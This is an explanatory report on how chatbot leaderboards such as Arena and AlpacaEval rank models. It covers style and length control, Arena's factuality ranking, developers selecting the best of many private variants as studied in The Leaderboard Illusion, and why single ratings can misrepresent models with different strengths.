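Suppose W and Z meet in 1,000 battles without ties. For simplicity, length is the only difference in style, and the longer response is always longer by one standard deviation. W usually writes the longer response.

| W's response | Battles | W's wins | W's win rate | W's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 800 | 476 | 59.5% | 67 points |
| Shorter | 200 | 95 | 47.5% | −17 points |
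| All battles | 1,000 | 571 | 57.1% | 50 points |

In the first row, W's lead is its strength plus the value of length, and in the second row it is its strength minus that value. W's strength is therefore half the sum of the two leads, or 25 points, and the value of being longer is half their difference, or 42 points. Style control halves W's lead over Z, from 50 points to 25, so W would win 53.6% of battles at equal length.

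The calculation depends on the 200 battles in which W wrote less. If W's responses were always longer by the same amount, we could not tell from votes between W and Z whether people preferred W or just longer responses. The fit would then have to rely on battles between other models.

On the real leaderboard, small models dropped the most. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while the much larger Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. If the adjustment is right, the small models had seemed close to the flagships partly because they wrote long, well-formatted responses. *What Wins a Vote?* reports even larger changes on France's live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026. Switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

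Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. A rating gap there predicts the win rate between responses of similar style, but the models' actual responses may differ in style. In Huang and colleagues' second round, the adjusted ratings put Nvidia's model level with the one trained by GPT-6 Astra, at 1,054 and 1,061. Yet Nvidia's model won 39 of their 65 battles in a follow-up round and lost 18. The ratings leave out the follow-up battles that used web search. For someone who plans to use the two models as they are, those 39 wins are probably more informative than the adjusted tie.

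### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

Style control borrowed its approach from AlpacaEval, the model-judged benchmark with a single baseline, where models could easily score higher by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when asked to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

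"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fits a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length between its response and the baseline's, and the difficulty of each instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win rate over AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

Adjusting for length narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It worked less well for Claude 2.1. Asking that model for detail instead of brevity tripled its odds of winning before the adjustment and still doubled them afterward. Some of the remaining gain may reflect better answers, since a model told to be concise can leave out useful information.

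The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though an improvement of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter responses, gained the most. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 moved up 20 places when its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

### Tone and loading time

In April 2025 LMArena also tested *sentiment control*, which adds emoji and tone to the features. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%.

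Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, winning 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users ask for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me". A rude response to such a prompt follows the user's instructions.

The coefficients for tone were much smaller than these win rates suggest. They ranged from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one, while the coefficient for length was 0.238 and the one for emoji was close to zero. Much of the apparent advantage of cheerful responses probably came from their length or from the models that wrote them. Even so, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell when LMArena applied the full set of controls, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

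SEAL Showdown adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Scale AI found that users preferred the slower response, perhaps because they took a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th.

That change is hard to interpret because thinking takes time and can improve an answer. In the earlier example, W takes 40 seconds at its default effort and Y takes five. If W wins because the extra time let it find a mistake, adjusting for loading time could remove part of a real advantage. W would also still be too slow at that setting for someone who needs an answer in ten seconds.

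Adjusting for formatting is easier to justify when the interface causes the difference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown, the simple code for headings and bold text, when Scale AI ran them through the API. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. A customer could get much the same benefit by asking for formatted answers.

### Whether the adjustment removes real merit

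W's lead over Z in their 1,000 battles has two possible explanations. W may pad its answers, and voters may mistake the padding for thoroughness. Or W may write more when a question needs it, for example by showing each step of a calculation, and win because the steps help. Both explanations fit the same table of results and the same adjusted lead of 25 points. If the first is right, style control has removed a bias, but if the second is right, it has removed half of W's real advantage.

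LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced the method, and planned randomised trials to address it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports the second explanation for model judges. In its controlled experiments, length affected verdicts by changing how much information a response contained.

One way to test style control is to check whether it brings rankings closer to other measures of ability. *What Wins a Vote?* compares the French rankings with seven capability benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, although none of the changes was statistically clear. With the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. The comparison covered only 38 models and left out GPT-5.3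 and Mistral Medium, whose live ranks had changed a lot. The results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, but they can't rule it out.

AlpacaEval's improved correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't contradict this, because its length adjustment and Arena's style control have different aims. AlpacaEval is meant to predict human votes, so its developers could check whether correcting for the model judge's preference for longer answers brought the results closer to those votes. Style control adjusts the human votes themselves, so they can't also be used to check whether the adjustment was right. The case for adjusting is therefore stronger when the judge is a model.

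The adjustment may also be incomplete. In Huang and colleagues' first round, a model's median response length correlated with its raw rating at 0.78 and with its adjusted rating at 0.72. Either the models that wrote more really were better, or the four features don't capture everything people like about longer responses.

### One coefficient for every developer

Arena estimates one coefficient for length and applies it to every model. This assumes that extra length affects votes equally for every model and on every prompt.

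In the French data, however, the effect of formatting seems to vary with the topic and the models' ratings. Bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning on politics and 15% on education, though the estimates for single topics are imprecise. Lists helped in battles between low-rated models (+14%) but not between top-rated ones (−5%). A coefficient based on all models could therefore correct for a preference that voters do not have when they compare two flagships like W and X.

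Suppose W and X are rated 1500 and 1490, and both write responses one standard deviation longer than the other models'. Voters like W's extra detail, which raises its rating by 60 points, but X's extra text is mostly padding and raises its rating by only 20. A shared length coefficient of 40 points lowers both ratings equally, to 1460 and 1450, so W keeps its 10-point lead. Separate coefficients would lower W to 1440 and X to 1470, putting X ahead because voters valued its extra text less.

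Separate length coefficients are not an obvious improvement, because they lower the score most for the developer whose extra length is most useful. AlpacaEval uses a separate coefficient for each model, which has a related weakness. If a developer cut its model's responses short on instructions the model handled badly, the regression could attribute those losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues, who found this weakness, added a mild penalty on large length coefficients to prevent it.

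The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and made the unadjusted Bradley–Terry ratings the default on its search leaderboard.

Earlier votes from the same platform show one likely reason. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models with web search. Voters preferred longer responses, but the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall and only 0.156 for factual lookups, where a user may want just a date or a name. Voters also preferred responses with more citations. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.273) as citations that supported the claim beside them (0.285).

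An evaluator could add the number of citations to the style features, but that would penalise a model as much for citations that support its claims as for those that don't. Someone has to read the sources to tell which citations do.

### Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that directly accounts for factual errors. Like style control, it addresses the worry that an attractive response can hide mistakes. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the ranking is available for the text and search leaderboards, but users have to switch it on.

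Arena samples battles at random and splits each response into claims. It keeps objective claims that someone could check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old", and drops those like "The current president is doing a good job". Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy it has already verified.

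By launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Text responses contained five claims on average, and search responses contained nearly ten. About 87% of the claims in text responses and 89% of those in search responses were true.

Each battle then gets a factuality result as well as a human vote. If *t* is the average probability that a response's claims are true, the result for A is

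1 / (1 + e^(−(t(A) − t(B))/T))

where *T* controls how much a given difference counts. Many responses make no checkable claims, so Arena needs further rules.

| Which responses make checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | Calculated with the formula above |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | Loss for the response with the claims |
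| Neither | None, so only the human vote counts |

A model whose answers contain no claims can never lose on factuality. Human votes are supposed to stop such a model from ranking highly, since people rarely like uninformative answers.

Arena fits one set of ratings to both kinds of result, with a weight *w* on factuality, which is 25% by default. With only two models, and if each part of the fit averages over its own battles, this amounts to

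combined win rate = (1 − w) · share of human votes + w · average factuality result

Suppose W's average factuality result is 45% against both X and Y. Its combined win rate against X is 0.75 × 51.4% + 0.25 × 45%, or 49.8%, so X moves just ahead. Its combined win rate against Y is 59.3%, which reduces its lead over Y from 100 points to 65. W would fall behind Y only if its factuality result were below 8%. At this weight, accuracy can easily decide a comparison between two flagships but will seldom reverse a large difference in popularity.

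### What the pattern by developer depends on

As Arena increased the weight on factuality, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, and most open-source models fell by less. The trends were similar on the search leaderboard.

A falling score means that a model does worse on factuality than on human votes, compared with the other models, but does not by itself mean that the model is inaccurate. Arena found only a weak correlation between factuality and votes, so a model that leads in popularity will usually be closer to average in accuracy, and its score will fall as accuracy counts for more. Most of the top models did fall. Some of the decline among Claude and Gemini models may reflect their popularity, although Arena also concludes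 that OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual.

Models from the same developer can also behave differently. Gemini 2.5 was more factual than later Gemini models, and the Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than Grok 4. A buyer should look up the specific version instead of relying on the developer's overall record.

The automated checker could also affect the pattern. Suppose 9% of claims are false, and the checker catches all of them but also rejects 5% of the true ones. It would mark 13.6% of claims as false, close to the 13% that Arena reports for text, but a third of those claims would actually be true. If such mistakes affected every model equally, they would largely cancel out. But if the checker often rejected true claims about recent events or obscure subjects, it would penalise models that make more of them. A checker might also miss errors made by models from its own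 developer because it makes the same errors. Arena did not name the language models behind its search agents in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the ranked developers supplied them.

The scoring counts each claim equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers a response's score no more than a wrong founding date. Arena describes the checking as "very pedantic". In its example, a helpful response with many claims, 90% of them true, would lose to one with very few claims that are all true. Models that volunteer more detail may therefore do worse, and length again affects the result, this time in favour of shorter responses.

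Arena also chose *T* so that factuality results vary as much as human votes do. If about a third of votes are ties, a typical factuality result has to favor one side by around 90% to 10%. Since most claims are true, fairly small differences in accuracy must often count as clear wins. A larger *T* would make the results less extreme and shrink the differences between developers.

The 25% weight is a judgment about how much accuracy should matter. Users can't change it on the leaderboard, and it won't suit all of them. Models were least factual on legal and government tasks, where a false claim can also have serious consequences, so a law firm choosing between W and Y might want a much higher weight than someone who wants help with a birthday speech.

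## How developers can influence their own results

A platform's ratings depend partly on what developers choose to enter. A developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, enter a version that differs from the one it sells, or train on the prompts and votes that the platform collects. People can also manipulate votes, and platforms use filters to limit this.

### Publishing the best of several scores

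Suppose X's developer trains ten slightly different variants of X, and all ten have the same true rating of 1490. It tests them on a voting platform under code names. Each measured rating has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 points, so about two thirds of the scores will fall between 1480 and 1500. The highest of the ten will probably be above that range. If the developer releases that variant with its score, the expected gain is

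expected gain = k(N) · standard error

where *k(N)* is the average of the highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Equally good variants tested | k(N) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

With ten variants, X's published rating would be about 1505 on average. W, whose developer tested only one version, would average its true 1500, so X would usually rank higher despite being the weaker model. A gain of 15 points means winning only 52.2% of the time against an equal opponent, but it matters on a leaderboard where seven points separate the top two entries.

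The number of votes affects the gain more than the number of variants does. Going from 10 variants to 27 adds only five points, while collecting four times as many votes on each variant halves the standard error and therefore the gain. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 decisive votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, slightly more than Arena's minimum of 1,000.

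Selection also makes the published confidence interval misleading. If a developer publishes the best of ten equally good variants, the 95% interval lies entirely above the true rating 22% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single variant. With 27 variants, this happens about half the time.

### When fresh votes remove the gain

After the release, new people vote on the chosen variant, and its luck in the first round has no effect on their votes. If the platform calculates the rating only from these new votes, the expected gain disappears at once. If it pools old and new votes, the gain shrinks gradually. With 1,200 votes from before the release and 1,200 from after, X's 15-point gain would fall to about 7.5 points. It would take 10,800 new votes to bring the gain down to 1.5 points, and the developer may have announced the higher score long before then.

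Fresh votes remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If the ten variants' true ratings also differed, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured score would be about 22 points above the variants' average. Half of that lead would be luck and would disappear, leaving a real advantage of about 11 points with the platform's voters.

It's debatable whether the remaining 11 points are a problem. The developer has found a version that people prefer, and customers can use it. But W's developer might have found an equally large improvement by testing ten variants of its own, so W's lead or deficit would partly reflect how much each developer tested.

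### The evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The most detailed study of these practices is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), which covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. The researchers combined public data, the leaderboard's history, Cohere's own records and about 5,800 battles they had scraped from the site. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to get too few battles.

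*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified private variants by asking anonymous models who had made them and looking for consistent answers. This method can misattribute some models. Between January and March 2025, it found 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on the leaderboard for models that read images. The startup Reka had one private variant, and academic labs had none.

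Meta could choose among the results of 27 variants, but the researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not tell how much Meta gained. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, luck alone would have added about 20 points to the highest score.

Singh and colleagues also ran private tests themselves. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the platform. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be due to chance. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce at those sample sizes, so it probably includes some real difference.

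#### Battles and retirements

The study also found that the platform showed some developers' models much more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

These maximums are probably too high. The scraped sample contained only about 65 battles a day if it was spread evenly, so daily figures vary by chance, and each maximum is the highest of many such figures. Developers with more models also had more chances to record a high figure. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, and the platform has said that it showed new and leading models more often.

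Retirement also affected open models more. The platform's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This was true of 80% of closed models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of models the researchers classed as fully open-source. A closed model was therefore more than one and a half times as likely as an open one to remain active.

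Retiring a model from a leaderboard can distort the ratings if users' prompts change afterwards. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through, as the second task became more common, changed the final ranking. The researchers chose models whose strengths differed sharply between the tasks. One model won 90% of its battles against another on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it was on the real leaderboard.

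#### The value of Arena's data

More battles also bring a developer more data. A developer that serves its own model through an API receives every prompt the platform sends to that model. If another company hosted the model, as often happens with open-weight models like Z, the developer could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Private variants also increase a developer's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

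Past prompts are useful to developers because users repeat them. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. LMArena has since said that around 70% of each month's prompts are new, and argued that this makes the prompts a model will face impossible to predict. That claim seems too strong, because the other 30% are partly predictable and a new prompt can closely resemble an old one. The platform's later filter for very common prompts should reduce the benefit of memorising them.

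To estimate the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of Arena data and keeping the amount of training fixed. GPT-4o then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. The researchers also measured each version's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
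|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the study's widely quoted "112%" gain, or about 200 rating points by the usual formula. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training improved the model's answers to Arena-style requests but not its knowledge. However, the study used a small model and a model judge, and the training data came from the same platform as the test prompts. A flagship model already trained on millions of its own users' conversations would probably gain much less.

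### Arena's reply and what the data can settle

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the platform welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed several findings.

The sharpest dispute was over the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary but about 50 points for twenty in their main text, perhaps because they revised the simulation without updating the summary. The platform objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the result. In the platform's own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points.

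The formula for the expected gain supports the platform's figure. If a third of the votes are ties, choosing the best of 50 variants would gain about 12 points with 3,000 votes per variant, or about 20 with 1,000. The larger estimates of 50 to 100 points are plausible only if the variants really differed in strength. The private scores could show whether they did, but only Arena and the developers have them.

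LMArena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical Aya models overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. This is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a developer can benefit from a chance difference by publishing only the higher score.

The disagreement about open models' share of the data is mostly about whether to count open-weight models. LMArena criticised the study for reporting a share of 8.8% and put the true figure at 40.9%. The study's published version reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Closed models received about 60% on either count.

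Both sides have a point about access to private testing. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the platform had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. The counts don't show whether the developers who didn't use private testing knew about it.

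LMArena was right that the 112% gain was measured on Arena-Hard, not by human votes, so it doesn't show much about how large a gain would be on the live leaderboard. But training on Arena's data can improve a live ranking. In October 2026 Arena reported that training on 5 million of its votes had raised FLUX.2-dev, an image model, to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard, though chat models may respond differently.

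The last disagreement is about values. LMArena argued that if private testing and data help developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues saw a risk that developers would improve their results on one leaderboard without making better models. More votes can't settle this, because it depends on whether Arena's voters and prompts resemble the people and tasks a reader cares about. The Decoder reported similar doubts from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had found a top-ranked Gemini model disappointing in his own work and a much lower-ranked Claude model among the best he used.

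### The case of Llama 4 Maverick

Weeks before the study appeared, Meta's leaderboard entry for the new Llama 4 Maverick had shown a different problem. The entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the model that people could download. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, the platform wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

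The platform published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could see what voters had preferred. It also added the downloadable version, which did significantly worse, according to The Decoder. The experimental version did worse when the platform controlled for style and tone, which suggests that presentation had helped it.

New votes would not have corrected this rating, because voters would still have been judging the same experimental version. They may really have preferred its answers, but anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank received a different model. Suppose Z's developer entered a chat-tuned version rated 1490 and released the ordinary Z, rated 1450. A customer would expect Z to win 48.6% of battles against W, but it would win only 42.9%.

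The platform described Meta's reading of its policy as different from what it expected of developers, and announced that it would change the rules.

### The rules as they now stand

Arena still allows developers to test several variants of an unreleased model. Each variant has its own anonymous label and stays on the platform until it has enough votes (at least 1,000) or the developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer. Developers can't withdraw a public model from testing, and Arena publishes its score when testing ends. The best-of-many problem therefore remains only for unreleased models.

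If a developer later releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed using this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and keeping it until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The rule that Arena introduced in September 2025 covers every model tested anonymously before release, but Arena does not state how many fresh votes are enough or whether the older votes stay in the calculation. If the older votes do stay, some of the gain from selection will remain in the score after the label is removed.

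A model can also join the leaderboard shortly before its general release if Arena offers it in direct chat and the developer publicly promises to release it within two weeks. The developer also promises in writing that the released model will be identical. If it isn't, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again. This rule addresses the Maverick problem, although Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a small change in a closed model.

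Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations, and Arena has adopted only some of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no retractions | Scores of unreleased variants stay private |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Reasons for retirement, but no shares by type |
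| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from battles |

Publishing every score would let readers calculate the expected gain from selection. It would also discourage developers from testing early or experimental models, since a poor result would stay public. Publishing only the number of variants and how many votes each received would mostly avoid this problem and still let readers roughly correct for selection.

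Arena still shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models, after using tools to remove personal information. A developer that tests more variants can therefore get more data, as well as more scores to choose from.

A limit on live variants would also restrict selection less than it would have in 2025. Arena suggests using AutoEval, its system for predicting votes, to shortlist the most promising models before live testing. A developer could compare a hundred candidates this way and enter only one. That model's initial AutoEval score would have selection bias, because the developer chose the model for that score, but the human votes on it would not.

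### Commercial ties

Arena now earns money from developers that it ranks. In September 2025 LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives companies and model developers detailed results and samples of user feedback. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026), the service's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue isn't guaranteed to recur. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly cite Arena's rankings when they launch models, which gives them a strong interest in the results.

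The concern is that Arena might avoid decisions that would upset its customers. In March 2026, TechCrunch introduced a podcast interview with the founders by asking whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest, and it described the companies being ranked as Arena's "backers". But the investors named in the announcements of LMArena's $100 million round in May 2025 and Arena's $150 million round in January 2026 are mainly venture capital funds and the University of California's investment arm. The developers therefore seem to be customers rather than major shareholders, although the May 2025 list ended with unnamed "others".

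Arena responds that it evaluates every public model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest, and keeps the leaderboard free. It also promises flexible prices for open-weight developers and non-profit institutions. Its ranking code and some of its data are public. Arena has a business reason to keep these promises, since customers would have little use for a ranking that people no longer trusted.

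Favouring one developer is also risky for Arena because its rivals are customers too. If W's developer gained an unfair advantage, X's developer would have good reason to complain. That risk is less of a safeguard against rules that benefit all paying developers at the expense of those that pay little or nothing. Private testing is the clearest example. The paid service covers models awaiting release, so a strict limit on private variants could now reduce Arena's income as well as its workload.

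None of the evidence so far shows that payments have changed a model's rating, but outsiders can check only part of the process. Singh and colleagues found that the datasets the platform released left out battles with private models, and only Arena has the records needed to check whether paying developers get more variants or more battles.

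## What a win rate between unlike models shows

Even if every developer enters the model it sells and every vote is honest, a rating describes each model with one number. The gap between two models' ratings has to predict the result on whatever prompts a reader has in mind and also agree with both models' results against other models. The gap can fail at both when the models have different strengths.

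### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

No set of ratings can reproduce *non-transitivity*, where A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. A's rating would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's at least as high as A's.

Unlike models can produce this pattern even if every judge is consistent. Suppose A, B and C are good at different things, and the prompts are split equally among three kinds. Within each kind, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, with the following ratings.

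| Prompts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1600 | 1400 | 1200 |
| Writing | 1200 | 1600 | 1400 |
| Facts | 1400 | 1200 | 1600 |

A beats B in 76% of battles on coding, 9% on writing and 76% on facts, which averages 53.7%. B also beats C 53.7% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 57.3% of the time, but A wins only 46.3%. If the model is fitted to equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, it gives A, B and C the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

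A simple test for this problem is to convert each win rate into a rating gap and add up the gaps around a loop of models. W is 10 points ahead of X, X is 40 ahead of Z, and Z is 50 behind W, so the total is zero. In the new example, each model is about 26 points ahead of the next, and the total is 77. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly if and only if every loop adds up to zero.

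The example needed gaps of 200 to 400 points within each subject, and strengths that balanced exactly, to produce even a fairly weak cycle. Outright cycles between whole models should therefore be rare. A milder fault, in which A beats C but by the wrong amount, should be more common.

A judge's preferences can also form a cycle on a single prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A judge might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its creativity, and C to A for its much clearer layout.

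Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted such contradictions in the verdicts of two model judges on AlpacaEval's instructions, using four sets of three models. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were contradictory on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when all three models were of similar strength. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were contradictory on 20.9% to 22.9%. Choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce contradictions on 25% of instructions, so by this measure GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly better than chance.

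Much of the inconsistency came from the order in which the responses were shown, which affected at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference to its preferences. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but produced more cycles.

Most of these contradictions averaged out over many instructions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge every pair of 20 models in both orders, and found no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A overall. But some win rates differed from what the other results predicted. GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time too. It won 72%, a difference of 33 rating points.

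Errors of that size can reorder a list that depends on one baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a given pair of rankings. Ratings fitted to comparisons between every pair of models matched Chatbot Arena's order slightly better than AlpacaEval's own method did, with a correlation of 0.964 instead of 0.950.

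Human votes have the same fault. Xing found a cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise would explain. So ratings don't fit those votes exactly, though we can't tell from this alone how many ranks the misfit would change.

### Close models and hidden differences

The Bradley–Terry model reads a win rate near 50% as a sign that two models are about equally good. Xing points out that there is another possibility, which is that one model is much better in a way that voters rarely notice. In his model, the log-odds of a vote are

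default preference + attention · real difference

where "attention" is how much of the real difference the voter takes in. A voter can see at a glance that one answer is muddled, but has to do some work to find a wrong date in a fluent one.

If voters notice different things in different pairs, the ratings can rank the models in the wrong order even when the better model wins every pairing. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Voters notice that C's answers are disorganised compared with B's. Next to A's, C's answers look fine but contain more errors, which voters mostly miss. With 1,000 votes on each pair, the results might be as follows.

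| Pair | Wins for the first model | Wins for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 514 | 486 |
| A and C | 514 | 486 |
| B and C | 571 | 429 |

A wins both of its pairings, but B has more wins in total, 1,057 to A's 1,028. Since each model has the same number of battles, the fit ranks B first, about 7 points ahead of A. More votes in the same proportions would only make the wrong order look more certain.

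Under Xing's model, halving voters' attention also quadruples the number of votes an evaluator needs to tell which of two models is better. It may therefore be cheaper to get voters to pay closer attention, for example by highlighting the claims on which two answers disagree, than to collect more votes.

The time a voter takes could help distinguish a close pair from one with a hidden difference. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. The choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This result may not apply to chat answers, where a vote may be slow just because the answer is long.

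### An even result that hides opposite ones

An overall win rate can mislead even when only two models are compared. If W beats Z on 70% of coding prompts and Z beats W on 60% of writing prompts, W's overall win rate depends on the proportion of coding to writing prompts.

| Share of coding prompts | W's win rate against Z | W's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −70 points |
| One third | 50% | 0 points |
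| 57% | 57.1% | 50 points |
| All | 70% | 147 points |

The third row matches the ratings used so far, 1500 and 1450. On a platform where only a third of the prompts are about code, the same two models would tie. The choice between them would still matter a good deal to a programmer and to a novelist, though a reader might conclude from the tie that it doesn't. Someone who does both kinds of work would do best to use W for code and Z for prose.

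Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let a model's strength vary with the prompt:

strength of model *i* = a(i) + b(i) · x

Here *x* is a feature of the prompt, such as its length. They applied this to five older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna 7B, in a dataset of about 55,000 Arena votes. The estimated order changed as prompts grew longer. The ranges of possible ranks also widened, until the votes no longer supported any order among several of the models.

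The widening ranges are a useful warning to anyone who picks a model from a small category. The changes in order are weaker evidence, because any two straight lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel. If the lines cross at a length that few prompts reach, the crossing may come from the decision to fit straight lines rather than from the votes.

Length is a crude description of a prompt, and topic may not be much better. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, note that a label such as "Mathematics" covers both recalling a fact and working through a long derivation. They grouped prompts partly by which models did well on them. On three sets of benchmark questions, the resulting rankings predicted new comparisons about 18 percentage points better, on their measure, than rankings by topic label did.

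That gain depended on having the result of one comparison on each new prompt. Without that result, the advantage over grouping prompts by their wording fell from 18 points to about one. The study also used benchmark scores instead of human votes. So topic labels seem to miss a lot, but we don't yet have a good way to tell from a prompt's text which model will do best on it.

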